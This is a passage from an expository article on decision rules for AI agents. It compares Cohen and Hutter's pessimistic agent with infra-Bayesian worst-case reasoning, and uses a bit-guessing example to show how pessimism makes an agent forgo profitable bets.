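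The two approaches would be difficult to merge because Cohen and Hutter's guarantee depends on the copy-until-E model's veto. If an infra-Bayesian agent puts that model in a separate hypothesis, the other hypotheses can outweigh it unless the loss it predicts is large enough. A designer could apply the β-rule to whole hypotheses and require an action to beat the default in the worst case of every hypothesis retained. That would protect the agent from traps and some missing models, but would also restore the vetoes of contrived models.

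### Why assume the worst?

One critic wrote in a forum post that there is no obvious philosophical reason for an agent to be pessimistic just because it has no probabilities. A commenter replied that an agent can't optimise what it can't predict, so it should expect worse results in those parts of the world than in the parts it can steer. This supports expecting mediocre results, but not the worst possible ones.

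Appel and Kosoy defend the worst-case value as the minimum an agent is guaranteed. They call the imagined opponent "Murphy", and note that the agent will do better than its guarantee if Murphy doesn't exist. In the comments on their post, a defender added that some other decision rules are also worst-case rules, though they don't look like it. Supporters also point out that agents can learn many natural classes of hypotheses by this standard, whereas stricter standards often make learning impossible.

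These replies explain why someone might trust the agent when it acts, but they don't show that it loses little by refusing to act. Suppose each odd bit in the guessing game is 1 with probability 0.9. Betting on 1 would gain 0.8 on average each time, but an agent that knows only that even bits are 0 passes on every odd bit.

Adding more specific hypotheses remedies this. As Appel and Kosoy point out, an agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. If the class also included "even bits are 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9", the agent would have to learn to earn about 1.8 for every two bits. But each addition makes the class harder to learn, and no agent can learn a class that covers every possible pattern in the odd bits.
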